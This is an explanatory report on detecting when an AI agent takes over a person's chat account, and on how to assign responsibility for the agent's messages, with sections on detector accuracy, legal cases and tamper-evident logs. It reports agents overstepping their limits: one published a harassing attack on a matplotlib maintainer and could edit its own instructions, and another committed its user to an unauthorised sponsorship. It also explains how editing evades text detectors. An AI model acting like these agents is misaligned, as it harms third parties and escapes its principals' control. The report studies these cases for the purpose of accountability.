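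*HACo-Det* tests whether detectors can identify which words in a text an AI wrote. Its 11,200 texts average 3,934 words, about 25 times the length of Nadia's thread. Language models paraphrased several passages in each text, and any words they left unchanged kept their human label. The best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 of 0.966 for sentences and 0.831 for words. It estimated the AI's share of a document to within about two percentage points on average. Methods based on token probabilities did no better than chance at the word level, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.51. DeBERTa also did poorly when the training and test texts came from different revision procedures, so its scores may not hold for the way Nadia edits.

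Thai and colleagues had language models edit human texts, using a pool of 303 instructions such as "Fix any mistakes". Instead of labelling words, they measured how much each edited version differed from its original, then trained EditLens to predict that difference from the edited version alone. EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy. It separated purely human texts from all the others with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for Pangram, a commercial detector from the company where three of the four researchers work. Binoculars had an accuracy of 68.6%, but its accuracy and F1 together match those of a detector that flags every text, so this result is weak evidence of what Binoculars can do.

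AI-edited and AI-generated texts also differ in style. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features of style in about 45,000 human and AI-generated texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. AI-generated texts used a wider range of words than human texts and used them more evenly. AI editing barely widened the range and made word use slightly less even. Its main effect was to lower the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs. The table gives the AUC for a simple classifier that used the 14 features, for EditLens, and for the average of their scores.

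| Texts to separate | 14 style features | EditLens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-generated | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human and AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AI-edited and AI-generated | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The bottom row matters most for handoffs, because it shows how well each method distinguishes a person who has a chatbot polish her messages from an agent that writes its own. Simple style features distinguished these cases better than EditLens did, which suggests that a handoff detector should include them. But the texts were encyclopedia articles, abstracts, forum answers and stories, and Shan and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to conversation.

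One score for a whole text also hides where the edits are. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word, then reports how much of the text the AI edited, how heavily, and the product of the two. A message with one rewritten sentence can have the same product as a message with light corrections throughout. The product rose after further AI editing, fell when people edited AI text, and hardly changed when people edited human text. So if a friend proofreads Nadia's messages, the edits probably won't make them look like an agent's.

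### Human passages inside AI text

Detectors that average over a whole text have trouble when human and AI writing alternate. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026), three open models continued articles and stories for about 220 tokens, and human passages then replaced randomly chosen portions. The table shows the share of AI texts that three detectors caught when each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of human texts.

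| Detector | No replacement | 20% replaced | 20% replaced, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 92.0% | 58.8% | 85.7% |
| Entropy gap | 91.6% | 61.5% | 84.6% |
| Average log-probability | 62.6% | 9.2% | 16.8% |

The entropy gap compares each token's log-probability with its expected value, like the score for single messages earlier (with the sign reversed).

A few very improbable words can cause most of the error in a message's average score. Suppose an AI message has 20 tokens that each score 0.4, and Nadia replaces one with a nickname that scores −10. The average falls from 0.4 to −0.12, and the message looks human. Clipping limits the effect by raising every score below a chosen floor to that floor. With a floor of −2, the average would be 0.28.

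Clipping can also make detection worse, because improbable words are real evidence of a human writer. It lowered the entropy gap's detection rate on unmixed AI text by 4.1 percentage points. In a second test, it made no difference to Binoculars or the entropy gap on paraphrased texts, which have changes in every sentence. So clipping helps when Nadia inserts a few words of her own into an agent's message, but probably not when she rewords all of it.

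### A limit on every text detector

No score can separate two sources that write the same things equally often. The standard measure of how much two sources differ is the total variation distance, or TV. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sources' probabilities for each possible text. Suppose there were only three possible replies to "Is it still available?" People choose them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an AI with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The differences add up to 0.4, so TV is 0.2. TV ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same text.

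Li, Chakraborty and Tewari credit Sadasivan and colleagues with studying how this kind of separation limits detection. The best-known result is a bound on the AUC of any detector:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The bound holds because, whatever rule a detector uses, the share of AI texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. At best, a detector would keep that full difference at every threshold until it flagged all the AI texts, which would give it an AUC equal to the right-hand side of the formula. With a TV of 0.2, the AUC can't exceed 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector would catch at most 25% of AI texts.

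The usual reply is that more text from the same source raises the distance, an argument that Chakraborty and colleagues developed. Suppose AI messages have some feature, such as a closing question, 60% of the time and human messages have it 40% of the time. For one message, TV is again 0.2. An observer who counts the feature over several independent messages can do much better:

| Messages from one source | TV | Highest possible AUC |
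|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

This reply is correct, and it explains why detectors do well on long documents and on accounts that an AI runs for months, but it applies less well to conversations with a handoff. Nadia's agent sends only four messages. Her own six may be useful as a baseline, but they are not samples of the agent's writing. Messages in one conversation also depend on each other, so four of them provide less evidence than four independent ones. And an observer can pool messages only by assuming that one source wrote them all, which is what the detector is supposed to determine.

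The distance varies from case to case, though. Nadia's habits may differ from her agent's by more than people in general differ from AI systems, which is why a personal baseline can help. A watermark makes the distance much larger for anyone who holds the key, while fine-tuning the agent on Nadia's messages would make it smaller.

Under heavy editing, even unlimited text may not be enough. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari model an editor who replaces a share of the AI's tokens with anything at all. For each possible human writer, they find the word choice that the AI favours most strongly compared with that writer. Let R be the ratio of the two probabilities for the writer where this ratio is smallest. If the replaced share is at least

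1 − 1/R

then a suitable choice of edits makes the AI's text follow exactly the same probabilities as that person's writing. No test can then tell them apart, whatever the length. Below that share, some test has error rates that shrink towards zero as the text grows.

Replacing a fifth of the tokens could be enough to avoid detection if R is 1.25, but the editor would have to replace 99% if R is 100. R is probably large for real models because it depends on the single most revealing word choice, and few people would edit in the best possible way to avoid detection. In chat, the shortage of text therefore probably limits detection more than editing does. The theorem doesn't establish how much text a reliable test would need, and the test requires information about the human writers and the share of tokens replaced, which an observer rarely has.

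### New models, languages and kinds of writing

A detector's error rates apply to text similar to what its developers tested. *mdok of KInIT* (Macko, 2025) describes the detector that won PAN's 2025 task on unmixed text. During development, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model had an AUC of 0.999 on the competition's validation texts. On 2,000 texts from 18 other collections, which covered seven languages and 75 AI models, its AUC was 0.65. Changes to the training raised this to 0.70, which may be an overestimate because Macko used the same 2,000 texts to choose the final version. The AUC of Binoculars, a detector that doesn't learn from labelled examples, fell from 0.92 to 0.64.

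Unfamiliar kinds of writing can raise the false positive rate too. The 2025 competition included 22 human texts from varied sources, such as old novels, scam letters and a treaty, and the average detector flagged 15% of them. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute all these errors to two texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. But two texts out of 22 can account for at most 9%, so either the detectors flagged other texts too or the organisers counted errors differently.

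An AI can also change its style on request. Telling the model to write like a seven-year-old was one of the most effective ways to evade the detectors, although it didn't affect Macko's. The 2026 competition again uses models instructed to change their style, according to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026). *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) still describes detection as a challenge, especially across different kinds of text. Asking a chat agent to write casually is an ordinary request, so an agent may evade a detector without anyone intending it to.

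Newer and larger models can be harder to detect even when the classifier was trained on their writing. Shan and colleagues used 14 features to identify text from OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model with 98.8% accuracy, but accuracy was only 79.5% for the 120-billion-parameter version. It was 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini.

Detectors mistake human writing for AI text more often when the writer is a non-native English speaker. One likely reason is that these writers use more common words, which raises any score based on token probabilities. It is unclear whether newer detectors have reduced the problem. PAN's 2025 test on mixed text drew on 5,843 essays by Asian university students and native speakers, but the published results don't report these essays separately. An observer therefore can't assume that a detector's average false positive rate applies to someone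 writing in a second language. Many non-native speakers also use language models to polish their drafts, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so even a correct flag may reflect polishing rather than a handoff.

### Why many alarms are false

Suppose a platform checks 1,000 threads and 50 of them contain a handoff. A detector with 90% sensitivity finds 45 of the 50. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags about 48 of the other 950 threads. Slightly more than half of its alarms are therefore false, although both error rates sound low.

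The result depends heavily on how common handoffs are:

| Threads with a handoff, out of 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Editing makes this worse. If it lowered the detection rate to 59%, as in the Binoculars test above, the second row would still have 48 false alarms but only 29 true ones.

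These rates are for whole threads. If errors are independent, a detector that judges each message separately can flag only about 0.5% of human messages to keep the share of ten-message human threads it flags to 5% or less.

More evidence can improve the odds that an alarm is true. In the second row, those odds are about even. If typing data with the same error rates also pointed to an agent, and its errors were unrelated to the text detector's, the odds would rise to about 17 to 1. A second text detector would add less, because two text detectors are likely to flag the same messages.

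### How well people can tell

Human readers face the same limits, since they have the same text. Visitors to Real or Fake Text (RoFT), the website that supplied Kushnareva and colleagues' texts, do a task close to Tom's. According to Bevendorff and colleagues, the site has collected more than 21,000 human judgements, which researchers can use to study how a model's size and settings affect people's accuracy. But the models were GPT-2, GPT-3 and others of that period, so the judgements are a poor guide to current agents.

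More recently, *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) tested whole discussions. It showed 203 participants Reddit posts, each with two discussions of the same length side by side, one written by people and the other by an AI. Participants picked the human discussion in 61% of 1,205 judgements, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 66% of the time when the AI was GPT-4o, but only 56% when it was Llama 3.

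Longer discussions weren't significantly easier to judge. Accuracy was highest with eight comments and close to chance with 16, perhaps because readers lost focus. Extra text helps statistical detectors more reliably. Tom's task is also harder than the participants', because he has no human version to compare against and doesn't know whether an AI is involved.

Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants which clues had helped, and analysed the answers of the 58 who were right at least 80% of the time. About half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour, and a fifth mentioned formal wording. However, each participant judged only about six pairs. If all 203 participants had been equally skilled, with a 61% chance of being right each time, about 51 would have scored that well by luck. The clues may therefore not distinguish good readers from poor ones.

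Practice may help people detect AI writing. Thai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Russell and colleagues as evidence that people can detect it effectively. For their own study, Thai and colleagues recruited three people who read a lot of both human and AI text every day. They gave these readers 100 human texts, each with two AI-edited versions, and the readers chose the version with more AI editing. Leaving out ties, the readers' agreement with one another and with an automatic measure of change was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is moderate agreement, and the task was fairly easy because the readers had the original in front of them. Even a practised reader of Nadia's messages would have no original to compare them with.

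### What a result can show about one person

A detector's output is easier to defend for a group than for a person. In the example with 1,000 threads, the platform flags 9.25% of them. If it knows both error rates, it can estimate how common handoffs are:

(9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 5%

The platform learns that about 50 threads contain a handoff, but not which ones. It could use this estimate to decide on its rules for agents, but not to make a decision about Nadia.

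In a case about one person, an investigator can report how much the result should change someone's mind. With the error rates above, an alarm is 18 times as likely in a thread with a handoff as in one without (90% divided by 5%). After an alarm, someone who already had good reason to suspect a handoff could be fairly confident of one, but not someone who had picked the thread at random. The factor of 18 is valid only if the error rates were measured on threads of similar length, language and topic, by writers like Nadia. A score such as "92% AI" on its own includes none of this information, and readers may mistake it for the probability that she used an agent.

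An alarm is a reasonable basis for Tom to phone Nadia before he travels, or for a platform to check which device sent the messages. It isn't enough on its own to close her account, discipline her at work or decide that she lied. The notice on a public demonstration of the detector, Hugging Face's *EditLens*, warns against using it for consequential judgements about real people. It also recommends passages of at least 50 words, but the longest message in Nadia's thread has 31.

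## Responsibility when a person and an agent share one account

If message 8 leads to a dispute, Tom might only want Nadia to keep to the message's terms, and may not care whether she or her agent wrote it. But if he accuses her of lying, he needs to know what she knew and whether she was in control.

There are two broad ways to assign responsibility for a shared account. Account-based responsibility makes the principal answerable for everything the account sends, so a handoff hardly matters. Control-based responsibility depends on what the principal knew, allowed and could have prevented.

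### The case for account-based responsibility

Tom can see which account sent a message, but not whether Nadia or her agent was in control when it was sent. Nadia chose the agent, gave it access to her account, and benefits from its work. She also could have limited what it was allowed to do. If she could escape a promise by blaming the agent, Tom would have less reason to rely on any message from her account, including the ones she typed herself.

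A fixed rule also makes costs predictable. Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) saw value in assigning responsibility in advance, for example through strict liability, which applies without proof of fault. Each party could then choose its safeguards and price its risk. But the participants wanted to divide responsibility among developers, platforms and users, while account-based responsibility puts all of it on the user.

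American law has covered contracts made by software since 2000. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the federal E-SIGN Act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds "without review or action by an individual at the time". Nadia's agent fits this definition when it sends messages 7 to 10. Under the Act, nobody can reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The courts must therefore decide when Nadia is bound.

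Tom could also argue from agency law. An agent's apparent authority can bind a person whose own words or conduct lead someone else to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. The doctrine usually concerns people who know they are dealing with an agent, whereas Tom thinks he is dealing with Nadia herself. But she made that mistake possible by letting software write under her name.

The best-known chatbot ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal considered this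 equivalent to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The ruling doesn't establish that a principal is always responsible for its software. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, after the tribunal found Air Canada at fault for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot was also openly the company's, and nobody disputed that it gave the answer. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts.

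### The case for control-based responsibility

Many judgements about a person depend on what they knew or intended. Suppose Tom reads in message 8 that the bicycle has never been in a crash, and Nadia knows that it has. She lied if she typed that claim herself, but not if her agent made it up, though she may still owe Tom money in that case.

When Nadia lets software answer questions about a bicycle, she doesn't agree to everything it might send. As in Matt Robb's keyboard sale, permission to reply to buyers may not cover arranging a visit. Permission to accept any offer above her lowest price wouldn't cover adding her helmet to the deal.

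Even if Nadia never saw a message, she may have supervised the agent badly. Someone who has seen an agent invent details and leaves it running is more careless than someone who tested it on earlier sales and gave it clear limits. To compare the two, a court has to know when the agent was in control and what its owner knew by then.

How much Tom trusts a message also depends on who wrote it. If he learns that an agent wrote messages 7 to 10, he might reasonably check the address again but still believe Nadia's own description of the scratch.

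A 2025 California law combines the two approaches. According to Baker McKenzie, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and how much others were at fault. If Tom sued in California, Nadia couldn't avoid liability by arguing that her agent acted on its own, but she could show that she had told it not to discuss the bicycle's history.

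### If message 8 makes a promise

Suppose message 8 promises Tom a full refund if the frame cracks within a year. Under contract law, the meaning of a promise generally depends on how a reasonable person would understand the words, whatever the sender intended. A seller might well make such a promise, and this one came from the account Tom had been bargaining with. Under account-based responsibility, Nadia owes him the refund if the frame cracks within the year.

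Under control-based responsibility, it matters whether she had authorised the promise. If she had told the agent never to offer guarantees, she can reasonably complain, but it makes more sense to complain to the agent's developer than to Tom, who couldn't have known about the instruction. His position is weaker if the promise was implausible, such as free repairs for life, or if the message said an AI assistant had written it, because he would then have had a reason to check with her.

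In a more expensive example from *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship he had not authorised, costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

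### If message 8 makes a defamatory claim

Suppose message 8 falsely says that the local bicycle shop sells stolen frames. The shop has never dealt with Nadia, so the argument about Tom's reliance on her account doesn't apply. In American defamation law, a claimant usually has to show that the publisher was at least negligent. A public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

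If Nadia typed the accusation, the court would ask what she knew about the shop. If her agent invented it, she had no belief about the shop, so the court would ask whether she was negligent in letting software send messages without review. Under account-based responsibility, the shop would receive compensation either way, but the court would treat a deliberate lie and poor supervision as the same wrong. Control-based responsibility therefore suits this claim better, although the account-based approach is better for the refund.

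### Disowned words and misplaced blame

When a person and an agent share an account, the person can avoid responsibility for their own words by attributing them to the agent, or be unfairly blamed for the agent's words, which they never saw. In both cases the person would say that the agent wrote them, so this explanation alone can't show which one happened.

| Who wrote message 8 | Nadia's explanation | Account-based result | Control-based result without good records |
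|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | "My agent wrote it" | She answers for it | She may escape responsibility |
| Her agent | "My agent wrote it" | She answers for words she never saw | The court may disbelieve her |

Holding people responsible for everything sent from their accounts stops them from escaping blame through false denials, but it also blames some people for their agents' words. Holding them responsible only for messages sent while they were in control can avoid both injustices, but this requires reliable evidence of who was in control. Text is poor evidence because an account holder can manipulate it. For example, she could write an accusation and run it through a chatbot before sending it, and the wording would then support her claim that an agent wrote it.

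### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes how Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. The account replied with a link to a post on the agent's blog that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent.

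Unlike Nadia's agent, MJ Rathbun had its own accounts. But its operator could instruct it at any time and could also post on its blog, so readers couldn't tell who had decided on the attack.

The operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reproduced their statement in a follow-up post on The Shamblog, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work and manage its own schedule. When it reported a comment, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported negative feedback, they told it only "you should act more professional". They left it running for six days after the attack.

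Even this statement is hard to interpret. The operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. The operator also shared the agent's "soul" document, which described its personality and included the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when that line had appeared. It is therefore unclear who wrote some of the agent's instructions, as well as who chose to publish the attack.

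Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave his odds for each:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without the operator's direction or approval | 75% | The research and writing were too fast for a person, and the posts read like AI text |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator was anonymous, could message the agent throughout and waited six days to come forward |
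| A person wrote the attack or prompted it in a chat | 5% | No attack of this kind was known, and people had posed as agents on Moltbook |

Timing was part of the case for autonomy. According to an earlier post on The Shamblog, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but much weaker evidence that nobody prompted the attack, because a single message from the operator would have left the same pattern. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

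Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation matters little to the public, since personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. It matters more for judging the operator, who either ordered an attack on a stranger or let an agent publish without review and then supervised it badly. The operator bears some responsibility in both cases but stayed anonymous, so Shambaugh could not hold anyone to account under either approach to responsibility.

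### Amazon v. Perplexity

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, customers shared their Amazon accounts with the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, an agent that can shop through the customer's login. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and identify its agents openly. Amazon sued four days later. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), the complaint alleged computer fraud because Perplexity didn't disclose when Comet was shopping for a person.

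Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. It barred Perplexity's agents from protected areas of the store (Law360, *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com*, 2026). At that stage, the judge did not accept that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to enter a site. A stay then suspended the injunction during the appeal.

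The appeal depended on who was entering Amazon's computers. Perplexity argued that only Comet's users were, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Stockopedia reports that at the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested the user might instead be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how this law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet's Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the page. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges relied on this design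 in concluding that the customer was accessing Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. In its latest decision on the appeal, on 10 September, the court left the August ruling in place, as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court, and *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals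 court something that its own servers contradicted. Around the same time, Amazon blocked Muse from its store, complaining that this agent didn't identify itself either.

The August ruling seems to favour account-based responsibility, because the judges treated the customer as the person acting. But they decided only who "accesses" a computer under these two laws. They wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. The ruling also might not apply to an agent that logs in from its developer's servers.

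Customers may now face more legal risk. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue Perplexity's users instead. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which bind the customers who accept them.

### Dividing responsibility with an interaction log

Neither dispute shows how to divide responsibility when a user sets a goal and an agent decides how to reach it. Yao proposes a framework for doing this in tort cases. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together, in which people intend a joint activity, fit their plans together, respond to each other, stay committed and know all this about one another. Yao uses these conditions as a checklist for finding where the cooperation between a user and an agent broke down, without claiming that AI systems meet them.

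The framework distinguishes tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift, and applies existing law to each. Collaborative planning has two forms:

| Type of interaction | Comparable area of law | Likely responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use: a person controls each step | Defective products and failure to warn | The user, unless the tool was defective or lacked proper warnings |
| Collaborative planning: a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, for risky means that the user neither controlled nor knowingly approved |
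| Collaborative planning: the AI recommends and a person acts | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | Depends on whether the system showed its sources and uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues a new goal | Employees who abandon their duties, and strict product liability | The developer |

A court would classify the harmful step, so one incident can involve several types of interaction. It would look for the answers to four questions in the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's outputs and actions, and any approvals:

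1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by affecting a third party or having legal consequences?

In Nadia's thread, the goal is to sell the bicycle. Promising a refund is a way to sell it, even if she never authorised the promise, so message 8 would count as collaborative planning. The accusation against the shop might also count if the log showed the agent was trying to stop Tom from buying there. If the agent insulted Nadia's neighbour for no recorded reason, that would be drift. The result could depend on how broadly a court describes the goal, since "complete the sale" covers more actions than "answer questions about the bicycle".

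Yao argues that a user who knowingly chooses an autonomous mode may bear more of the fault, but that permission to "send replies autonomously" doesn't include permission to invent defamatory claims. In the matplotlib case, Yao would look at how much freedom the operator deliberately gave the agent and whether the operator disregarded signs of trouble. The main liability could still fall on the developer or deployer if the system allowed publication without review.

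The log could show whether Nadia or her agent sent message 8, which would help with both injustices of a shared identity. Yao wants whoever controls the recording to preserve tamper-evident logs. If the logs were missing or selective, a court could draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it.

The framework works best when a company runs the agent and keeps the log. If Nadia ran a modified open-source agent on her own computer, she might control the log herself, and there might be no company that could reasonably pay for the harm. The framework also covers only tort. If Tom sued Nadia in contract over the refund, she might still have to pay him and then try to recover the money from the developer.

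### What a detector's finding could prove

If no log exists, one side might offer a text detector's result as evidence. The result would be irrelevant if Nadia is bound by any promise made from her account. Even if her responsibility depends on who was in control, the result is evidence only of who composed the words.

The matplotlib case illustrates the problem. A detector could help to rule out a human writer, but it couldn't separate an agent that acted alone from one that followed orders, because an AI composed the text in both cases. Suppose that Shambaugh's odds didn't already take the writing style into account, and that a detector flags 90% of AI texts and 5% of human ones. If it flagged the attack, his odds would change as follows:

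| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone | 75% | 79% |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | 21% |
| A person wrote it | 5% | 0.3% |

An attack ordered by the operator would remain about a quarter as likely as an autonomous one. The last row would fall less than this in practice, because Shambaugh's third explanation includes text that a person got from a chatbot.

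Message 8 would be even weaker evidence because it has only 31 words. At the rates Janga and Zhan measured for Binoculars on slightly longer texts of 50 tokens, an alarm would multiply the odds of AI authorship by about four. In a civil case, a claimant usually must show that a claim is more likely true than not. If the other evidence put the probability of AI authorship at 50%, an alarm would raise it to about 80%. If the probability started at 10%, an alarm would raise it to only about 32%.

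A court might also reject the evidence. When US federal judges assess expert evidence, they can consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong and whether specialists accept it. The error rate for short sales messages would be hard to supply, because published tests rarely use them.

Either side could also try several detectors and present only the result that best supports its case. If five detectors each have a 5% false positive rate and make independent errors, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will flag a human message as AI-written. A court should therefore require both sides to disclose every detector they tried, with its settings and results.

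Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology workshop thought probabilistic attribution might become an essential tool over time. For now, an alarm on message 8 could support a request for the agent's log and the platform's session data. If those records showed that the agent sent the message while Nadia was offline, the court would no longer need the detector's result. If the developer had failed to keep a log, an adverse inference could carry more weight than the detector's score.

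## Recording handoffs instead of inferring them

The software that switches control from Nadia to her agent can record exactly when the switch happens. If it does, nobody has to infer the time later from word choice or typing speed, and short messages are as easy to attribute as long ones. The record can also include what Nadia allowed the agent to do, which no detector can recover. But people and their software can omit, falsify or lose entries.

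### The record at messages 6 and 7

A useful record keeps apart who composed a message, who decided to send it and who gave permission. It also needs an entry for the handoff itself. Nadia's thread could leave these three entries:

| | Message 6 | Handoff | Message 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12:52 | 12:58 | 13:20 |
| In control | Nadia | Changes from Nadia to her agent | Agent |
| Words composed by | Nadia | – | Agent |
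| Decision to send | Nadia | – | Agent, without individual approval |
| Authorised by | Nadia | Nadia, by fingerprint on her phone | Handoff entry 7c20 |
| Code of this entry | a41f | 7c20 | e93b |
| Code of previous entry | 58d2 | a41f | 7c20 |

The handoff entry would also list the agent's limits:

- answer Tom's questions using only the listing and Nadia's earlier messages
- accept no offer below the price in message 6
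- give the address only after agreeing a price
- offer no guarantees and make no claims about other people or businesses
- pass its authority to no other agent
- stop at 14:00, or as soon as Nadia types in the thread

If the agent then promised Tom a refund in message 8, the record would show that the agent had broken a limit Nadia had already set. The record might not free her from the promise, but it would help settle whether she had been careless.

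In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) explains why each company's own records aren't enough. Suppose someone tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet nothing connects the charge to the instruction. Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number, which every company stores with its own record. The provider would also turn the user's request into limits, which the user approves before the agent starts and other systems can check before each action. In Nadia's thread, the code 7c20 could serve as the reference.

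### Labels on messages

The simplest record is a visible label, such as "Sent by Nadia's AI agent", on messages 7 to 10. Tom can read it without special access, but he can't check whether it is true. A label that the agent writes into the message survives copying, but anyone can type or delete such a line. The platform can instead display the label beside the message, which makes it harder to forge, but Tom loses it when he copies the text or crops it out of a screenshot.

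The wording also matters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a generic reference to an "assistant" as too ambiguous on its own, since an assistant could be a person. A label should also mark when control returns to Nadia, or Tom might think the agent wrote her next message.

### Tamper-evident logs

A log of control lists messages and handoffs in order. To make later changes detectable, the software gives each entry a code that depends on the entry before it:

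hₜ = H(entry t, hₜ₋₁)

H is a hash function, which produces a different code if even one character changes. If Nadia typed message 7 herself and later altered its entry to blame the agent, the entry's code would no longer match the copy stored in the entry for message 8.

But if Nadia controlled the whole log, she could recalculate every later code, so someone else has to keep a copy of a recent one. The platform could send the latest code to Tom's app with each message. The code would reveal nothing about Nadia's instructions, but Tom could use it later to prove that someone had changed the log.

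This method protects an entry only after it is written, so it can't detect an entry that was already false or an event that nobody logged. The agent also shouldn't be able to write to its own log. The agent in the matplotlib case could edit the file that described its personality, and with similar access to a log it could have added false entries about its operator's orders.

### Separate credentials

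If the agent has its own login, the platform's access log shows whether Nadia or the agent sent each message, and the platform can add the right label automatically. It can also block the agent without locking Nadia out. Technical standards for this are still in development. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft framework that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, has adopted and continued under another name.

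A login identifies an account but not who is using it. An agent working in Nadia's browser can send messages through her open session. Nadia could also log in as her agent to write something she wanted to disown.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

OAuth is a standard that lets an application use someone's account without knowing the password. The application receives a token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for software to act for a person. With impersonation, the token identifies only the person, so the service can't tell the software from the person. With delegation, the token identifies both.

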